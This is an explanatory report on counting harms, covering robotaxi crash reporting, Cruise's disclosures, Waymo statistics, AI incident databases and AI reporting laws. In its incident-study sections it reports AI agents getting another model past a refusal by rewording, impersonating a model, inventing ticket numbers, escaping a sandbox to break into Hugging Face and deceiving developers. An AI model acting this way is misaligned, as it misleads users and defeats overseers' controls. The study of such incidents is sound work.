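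Other present harms that make better stories may be stronger rivals for attention. Elliston Berry and Megan Garcia could each tell a committee what had happened to one child, and legislators could picture a rule that would have helped. A wrongly calculated debt offers neither as clear a story nor as obvious a remedy, and legislators who have just passed a law on deepfakes may feel less need to act on AI again that year. To test this, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and questions on each kind of harm before and after a dramatic case, including those about benefit systems that nobody calls AI.

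## Self-driving cars: what crash reports and mileage add to a viral crash

The Dutch parents had no way to find out how many others had received the same letters, but outsiders can count self-driving car crashes. American companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and the robotaxi operator Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Anyone who sees a viral crash can therefore check how many similar crashes have been reported and, for Waymo, how many miles its cars have driven.

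### What companies must report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required these reports under a standing order to named carmakers, suppliers and operators. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while a human driver stays fully attentive. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. This means the company can't leave out a crash because the software handed back control just before the impact.

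The duty to report begins when the company hears of a crash, even if it hears from a newspaper or a lawsuit and has not verified anything. A false or late report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written narrative.

The 2025 amendment relaxed several of the rules.

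| Type of crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian or cyclist | Within 1 day, with an update within 10 | Within 5 days, and only if a vehicle hit the pedestrian or cyclist |
| An airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | Within 5 days (towing counts only for automated driving systems) |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000 or the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle |
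| No crashes that month | A report saying so | Nothing |

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies had to keep staff on call over weekends and holidays to meet the one-day deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about noteworthy crashes. The agency expects time spent on paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

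Under the amendment, companies no longer have to report light bumps in which another driver ran into the automated car, so a drop in reports after June 2025 wouldn't show that the cars had become safer. The order has also never required companies to report their mileage or events in which nothing was hit.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software misclassified the crash as a side-on collision, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her.

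Some early news stories wrongly said that the Cruise car had caused the first collision. Cruise was determined to correct them and showed journalists a video that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that this focus on correcting the stories also affected what Cruise told officials. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on October 3. In those meetings, staff planned to play a full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Bad internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

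Cruise employees say they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. NHTSA also received the full video within hours. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

Cruise might not have kept its permit even if it had given a full account of the crash, since dragging an injured person is a serious fault in itself. But the department left the permit in place for three weeks after the crash, and its complaints, as Quinn Emanuel summarizes them, were about what Cruise had failed to disclose. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* quotes the law firm calling the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

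Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, but the firm was working for Cruise and had not interviewed the officials. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that postponed prosecution. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for reports that omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise had told reporters the truth about the hit-and-run driver, but a reader who knew only that would have thought the robotaxi was not at fault.

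### A cat, a child and 220 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also been the subject of several viral stories. In October 2025 one of its cars killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco. That autumn its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, and media around the world covered the collision, according to the Santa Monica Lookout's *Details of Waymo Collision with Child Released* (2026).

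The first account of the Santa Monica crash was wrong about where the child came from. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the child came from behind "a double-parked SUV", and NHTSA repeated this when it opened an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied the video, and its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five cars queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road in front of it. The correction matters because double-parking would have been another driver's offense, while a careful driver expects children to get out of cars queuing near a school at 8:30 in the morning.

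The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB doesn't give a speed at impact, but reports that she had minor injuries and walked to the curb.

Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in October 2025 and, according to Waymo, more than four million by early 2026. At the same crash rate per mile, that increase would roughly double the number of crashes each week.

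The crash rate itself takes only a few steps to work out. Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Crashes in which an airbag inflated make a good test because they are hard to overlook. Waymo lists these by type, and they add up to 66, whoever was at fault:

66 crashes ÷ 220.6 million miles ≈ 0.30 per million miles

Human drivers in the same areas have 1.68 such crashes per million miles, so over the same distance they would have had:

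1.68 × 220.6 ≈ 371 crashes

Waymo therefore had 305 fewer, a reduction of 82 percent. Its figures for injuries are similar or better.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |

Waymo cars were in six crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 81 expected for human drivers. The six presumably include the crash involving the girl in Santa Monica, which made news around the world even though Waymo's record on pedestrian injuries is especially good. These figures don't include KitKat's death, and there is no human rate to compare it with because police rarely record the cats that human drivers kill.

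### How well the comparison holds up

Many human drivers don't report their crashes, which makes them look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage on injuries would shrink from 82 percent to about 73 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, so that comparison probably understates its advantage.

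Crash rates also depend on where people drive, so Waymo counts only human crashes on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The human rate for airbag crashes, for example, is 2.13 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.19 in Los Angeles. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That makes it the right benchmark for judging what happens when robotaxis replace typical traffic, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

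The mileage comes from Waymo alone, and the Cruise case is a reason not to trust a robotaxi company's figures without checking them. But Waymo's airbag rate would match the human one only if its cars had driven about 39 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance it claims. The crash counts are easier to check, because Waymo publishes a list of the NHTSA reports it used.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Researchers went through companies' reports by hand and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and was 4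 percent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS included many minor collisions that Waymo's main measures leave out, which may explain much of the gap between its results and Waymo's. It could not calculate a rate for any other company because none of them disclosed its mileage.

Waymo's cars still haven't driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, which would mean two or three deaths over Waymo's distance. An operator as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 7 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which are quite unlike Waymo's streets. Waymo makes up for the shortage of miles by counting deaths and serious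 injuries together. Its figures imply about three such crashes when human drivers would have had 50, but it leaves out any case for which it couldn't get a police report in time.

### The fault the averages could not show

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. The car hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report. NHTSA opened an investigation because someone had filmed the incident. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt and a single incident as evidence. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

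According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, a software version that most of its fleet received in mid-September could cause a car waiting for a school bus to drive on. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. The new version changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, and the software could now classify a waiting car as being in the bus's way.

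The video alerted the regulator, but Waymo says its engineers found the cause in October while examining a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. The overall crash rate could not have revealed the problem, because one more injury crash would have raised Waymo's overall injury rate of 0.71 per million miles by less than 0.005, too little to notice.

Waymo updated all its cars by November 17. A week later, an NHTSA official asked the company about 19 documented school bus cases in Austin (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to The Robot Report, five of them happened after Waymo had assured the school district that it had fixed the problem. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. That figure doesn't measure whether the cars stopped for school buses,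 but he announced the recall in the same statement.

The cars kept passing school buses, at least once for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped correctly on January 12 and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

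In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The weekly number of incidents could still have fallen, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months and the period since the update was much longer. It would have fallen by roughly three-quarters, even allowing for the summer vacation, if the incidents had divided almost evenly between the two periods, but it might have risen if nearly all of them came after the update. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the total is confidential in NHTSA's filing (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but incidents don't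 always lead to citations, and the first one it knew of didn't.

The right measure of exposure is the number of times a Waymo meets a stopped school bus. Peña put it at "thousands" a week, according to Education Week (2026). Calculating a rate would also require Waymo to publish how many of those encounters went wrong. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

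### What carries over to chatbots and agents

In all three technologies, thousands or millions of copies run the same software. One Waymo passing a school bus was therefore good evidence about the whole fleet, while a human driver doing so reveals little about other drivers. A transcript of a dangerous chatbot reply is similar but somewhat weaker evidence, because replies vary with chance and with what the user wrote earlier. Waymo could also update every affected car in less than two weeks because it owned them all. A company can likewise update every copy of a chatbot it runs itself, but not every copy of an open-weight model.

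Harms from AI agents and chatbots are harder to count than car crashes. A crash has a time, a place, usually a damaged vehicle and often witnesses. An agent's break-in leaves logs, but its victims may not notice, as happened with Claude. A chatbot's part in someone's death may remain in dispute even after lawyers have read every message.

Exposure is easier to measure, at least for the companies, which know how many conversations and agent runs they handle. But conversations differ even more than streets do, and most carry almost no risk of the harm in question. A total count is therefore not enough, and the estimate of bad replies to suicidal users depended on a figure from OpenAI.

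The human benchmark is the hardest thing to reproduce for chatbots and agents. Police have recorded human crashes for decades on the same streets where self-driving cars operate. A chatbot could be compared with a crisis counselor, a friend or no conversation at all, and the choice might decide whether it looked dangerous. An agent would naturally be compared with an employee doing the same work, but nobody keeps public statistics on how often employees exceed their authority. A company could still compare each new model with the last one on the same kind of work. This would show whether the agents were improving, but not whether they were safer than the people they replaced.

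## Counting incidents from news reports and users' posts

Robotaxi operators have to report their crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Most companies don't have to report harm caused by their AI systems, so researchers count the incidents they can find in public sources, mainly news stories and social media posts. These counts are the basis for headlines saying that AI incidents have doubled or hit a record, and the totals depend heavily on how researchers turn the stories into entries.

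### From a news story to an entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event involving a harm or near miss, and for an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way. Their rules normally exclude thought experiments and failures confined to tests, so neither Colonel Hamilton's drone nor Claude's blackmail would qualify.

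The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in an entry's title until the company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a finding. The word stays if the company settles without an admission. Character.AI's part in Sewell Setzer's death remains an allegation under that rule.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mostly on software to count incidents in news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day involve AI. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It then classifies each article separately, and the group takes the most common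 label. About ten groups a day remain after this filtering.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm. This wording is stricter than the AI Incident Database's "alleged harm", but the OECD may apply it more loosely because it doesn't verify the articles. When a newspaper presents an unproven claim as fact, the model will probably classify it as an incident.

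How a database handles duplicates affects its totals even more. Suppose a family sues a chatbot company six months after a death and settles a year later. Editors of the AI Incident Database would attach every article about the lawsuit and the settlement to the entry for the death. The OECD monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The monitor also compares each new entry with the ten most similar old ones and may merge them, but many duplicates remain. For example, after researchers removed duplicates and composite reports from the monitor's 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025, the remaining entries covered four people.

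Human editors can't always settle what counts as one event either. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch benefits scandal as an example. It is unclear exactly when the faulty software came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. The scandal could count as one incident or as more than 40,000, one for each recognized family. The database's current rules also allow separate entries for a disinformation campaign and a single fake within it, if both are useful to look up.

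The two collections therefore differ greatly in size. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries in May, June and July 2026, or about 49 a month. The OECD monitor adds about ten incidents and hazards a day, or roughly 300 a month.

### What a rise in entries can mean

The OECD monitor's monthly count has been rising. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts, like counts of news stories, also go up when people use AI more or report more of the harm. ChatGPT's weekly users increased about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025.

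The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing an older kind of machine learning with language models. It has been relabeling earlier entries with them, but until it finishes, part of the rise may come from the new method.

The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That counts against the idea that journalists have become fixated on harm, but it doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share also falls when there is more news about other AI topics, such as product launches and share prices.

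The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and describes each theme's share of the coverage as rising, falling or intermittent. A theme's share can fall even as its number of entries grows. If the share fell by half while the total tripled, the theme would have 50 percent more entries than before.

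Counts from the AI Incident Database have a similar weakness. TIME reported that the database's incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and acknowledged that more media coverage was partly responsible. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) also found, in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of limits on data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. Growth measured from 2022 will therefore look too fast.

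If the entries are accurate and don't repeat one another, a count still gives a minimum number of incidents. Investigators can also use the first few entries of a new kind to decide where to look. Twenty entries about voice-cloning scams can't show how common the scams are, but they would be a good reason to ask banks for their fraud records.

### Six points at which a harm can drop out

For a harm to enter an incident database, somebody must notice it (detection) and connect it with an AI system (attribution). Somebody must then write it down, perhaps in a complaint or a company log (recording), and that record must become public (disclosure). The database's editors or software must then find the record (capture), and the harm must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

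Real harms can be delayed or left out of incident counts at different stages. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing (detection). The Dutch parents didn't know about the risk model (attribution). Some OpenAI employees said they had known about the German wiki for weeks before the public did (disclosure). An editor might decide that Robodebt's method of dividing annual income by 26 isn't AI (scope).

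In an invented example, an AI program that landlords use to screen tenants wrongly rejects 10,000 people in one year.

| Stage | What has to happen | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The applicant realizes the rejection was a mistake | 40% | 4,000 |
| Attribution | The applicant learns that software was responsible | 25% | 1,000 |
| Recording | The applicant complains in writing | 30% | 300 |
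| Disclosure | The complaint reaches a newspaper or public court file | 10% | 30 |
| Capture | The database's editors or software find it | 50% | 15 |
| Scope | It fits the definition of an incident | 80% | 12 |

Only about one case in 830 becomes an entry, although at least a tenth of the cases that reach each stage get through it. Even modest losses compound across stages, so if 80 percent of cases got through each of the six, only 26 percent would reach the database.

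Robotaxi crashes are much harder to overlook. If there were 100 crashes and 90 percent got through each stage, 53 would become entries. Someone comparing the two totals would think crashes were more than four times as common as wrongful rejections, when they were a hundred times rarer. Mengesha and colleagues describe this kind of bias in real news-based databases, which contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are slow or spread across many people.

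These losses rarely stay the same from year to year, so a doubling of entries doesn't necessarily mean a doubling of harm. If a newspaper series on tenant screening raised the share of complaints that became public from 10 to 30 percent, the 12 entries would become 36 even if the number of wrongful rejections stayed the same.

### Screenshots instead of news stories

Instead of news reports, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. The three researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argue that journalists prefer stories with a human victim or a measurable harm, and so miss most cases in which an AI agent quietly deceives its user. Databases may also take months to add a report.

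The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word linked to scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, they found 3,391,950 such posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, reduced these to 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", but its glossary describes them as reports that may or may not be credible.

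A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it on a scale up to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence pointed to scheming. A score of 5 meant that the post gave clear evidence of misaligned or covert behavior and mundane explanations were less plausible, but the evidence was partial, the behavior was fairly minor, or the source's credibility was in some doubt.

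Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. To remove duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups if their texts were similar enough and they described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. They checked 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, and 29 scored 7. Only the case of the agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer scored 8, and none scored 9.

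The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related" because they counted any that showed either misalignment or covertness, while scheming requires both. Some of their examples do involve deception. When Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, a programming agent, Claude Code reworded the request as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Another agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok told a user for months that reviewers were considering their suggested edits, and even gave them ticket numbers, but no such review existed.

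Other cases look more like accidents. Google's Antigravity, another programming agent, erased a whole drive, including years of photographs, when told to clear a cache. The paper itself says the software "misinterpreted" the request. This was one of the more serious harms in the collection. Most were minor or easy to reverse, because the agents mainly worked with code and data that had backups.

### How much the fivefold rise shows

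The study's best-known result is the increase over five months.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

If incidents had grown only as fast as posts on the subject, the last period would have had about 111 of them, so the growth in posts doesn't explain the other 208. A change of grader doesn't explain them either, because the same model scored every post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the rise is far too large to be due to chance, but a significance test can't distinguish more misbehavior from more reporting of it.

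The grader's accuracy is harder to judge. On 52 posts, its scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores matched each other. But 52 selected posts can't reveal a small error rate. If the grader wrongly gave a high score to just one in 500 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 367 false reports, or 41 percent of the 895. At a constant error rate, false reports would have grown only 1.7-fold, so they could inflate the total but not explain the rise.

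Screenshots are easy to fake, and one of the most viral from Moltbook showed a post that didn't exist. Links to shared chats are much harder to tamper with, but they don't cover most work by agents. The researchers told the grader to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible claims, which would catch careless fakes more often than good ones. Even an authentic screenshot may leave out what the user said beforehand. Several examples rely on the AI's confession when its user accused it of lying, but a chatbot that tends to agree with people may confess to something it didn't do.

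The most serious gap in the X study is that it counts events over a period without defining the group exposed to the risk. Mengesha and colleagues, who include Mylius, recommend asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among a defined group exposed to that risk. If the people who post such screenshots ran five times as many agents in March as in October, the rate of incidents per agent would not have changed. That is quite possible, because the last 32 days of the study began less than two weeks after Moltbook opened, and several of the examples involve OpenClaw, the software that most of Moltbook's agents used.

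Incident counts also depend on what users choose to post. Users rarely post about tasks an agent completed correctly, and as scheming becomes a popular subject, they may learn to recognize it and save the evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the rise. Selective posting can also make the count too low, because users who don't realize an agent has deceived them won't post about it. The researchers compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects of medicines. This comparison is sensible because such reports can show which drugs need investigating but not what share of patients each drug harms.

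The study is much stronger as proof that certain behaviors occur outside laboratories. That requires only a few authentic cases, and the fully documented attack on the programmer is one.

### A "record" that may not have been one

The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases for July 2026 and describes AI models as deceiving users "at record pace". Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* puts July's count at 306, up 93.67 percent from June, and the total since the count began at 1,664. These figures imply 158 cases in June.

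| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

Unless the centre changed its method, the count in July only returned to its level in February and March. Subtracting the study's 698 incidents and those of June and July from the total leaves at most 502 for the 80 days from mid-March to the end of May, or about six a day. The count thus seems to have fallen in the spring and recovered in the summer, which "nearly double" doesn't show. July was also the month in which OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which could have prompted more people to post about incidents of their own.

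The OECD monitor then recorded the July figure as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry covers more than 300 incidents, roughly the number of entries the monitor adds in a month. The AI-generated explanation for its label describes the harms as established and includes "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among them. The incidents were first reported as screenshots, most of which probably had the minimum score if July resembled the earlier months, but the entry looks like an official record of people coming to harm.

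### The list of 44

METR's list of agents that knowingly acted against their users' intentions has 44 incidents. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had full transcripts for its own cases, so it could see much more than a screenshot shows. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

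This list can't be used to calculate a rate either. METR picked its 18 cases as the most interesting from a quick review of cheating in its evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the Anthropic cases are about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has seven times as many cases as OpenAI, more likely because it publishes more about its models' failures than because its models misbehave seven times as often. A company that published nothing would not appear among the public cases.

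METR's observations about the incidents are more useful than its count of them. In five incidents, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to end up on the list. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or didn't disclose.

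The X study covers products that METR's public sources don't, such as Grok and Gemini, while METR's list relies less on what users noticed. Both include cases of agents that went beyond their instructions and then misled someone about it. Because the two collections tend to miss different kinds of incidents, finding this behavior in both is good evidence that it is real.

### What companies tell their investors

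Companies often know more about their systems' failures than reporters or users do. Those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses these disclosures to test whether the harms in incident databases match the risks that companies report.

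One study combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, then removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016. It used language models to help sort these incidents and the filings of 328 companies into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, it could compare the company's filings from before and after the event.

In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. In 44.5 percent it mentioned the risk both times, and in about 5 percent it did so afterward but not before. Only about 1 percent of incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents.

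Filings mentioned the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes or the supply of reliable information. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but no filing mentioned a risk of that type.

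Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings cover risks to companies and leave out much of the harm to other people. An overly strict comparison doesn't seem to explain this result. Even when they counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, companies missed 26 percent of incidents. If anything, the main comparison was generous, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

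The filings are more ambiguous evidence of what companies care about. A company may spend heavily on a problem that it doesn't expect to affect its share price, or list a risk mainly because its lawyers advised it to. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as an important risk rose from 12 to 72 percent. Warnings about cyberattacks also became more common after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011. More companies began to include them regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

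The study also starts from incidents already in a public database, most of which got there through the news. It can show that companies leave many publicized harms out of their filings, but not how they treat harms that nobody outside the company has heard of.

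## What reporting laws require and what a good report contains

Securities rules make companies disclose what might hurt their investors. Four newer laws require some AI developers to tell a government about harm to other people: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies must report "serious incidents" under the EU law and "critical safety incidents" under the three state laws.

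### The four laws

Two articles of the AI Act require reports of serious incidents. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. An incident is serious if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Reports under the two articles go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish the reports it receives.

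The three state laws follow a single template and define a critical safety incident the same way. They apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so they cover only a handful of companies.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Developers of frontier models | Same | Same |
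| Deadline | Article 73: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure. Article 55: "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest fine | Article 73: each country decides. Article 55: €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
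| Reporting duty begins | Article 55: August 2025. Article 73: see below | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, an agency whose software wrongly accused benefit claimants in 2026 would not have to report it under Article 73. In Illinois, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists incident reports among the duties that start in 2028. But in the law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures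 Act*, that date applies to audits and published safety plans, and the section on incidents sets no start date later than the law's own.

California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for failing to. The fines are small for companies of that size. For a company just above the threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. New York's law originally allowed fines ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

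The reports are short. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four things the state's form must include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so citizens will get only the yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

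### Would the Hugging Face intrusion have counted?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Six days later, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) that none of the three state laws would have required a report.

He was right about New York and Illinois because neither state's law takes effect until January 2027. But he seems to have meant the laws' content, and the definition is the same in all three, so the same test applies to each.

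The definition has four categories, and three require actual harm. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers narrowed some categories while drafting the bill to cover only incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

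The fourth category requires no harm. The model must have used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

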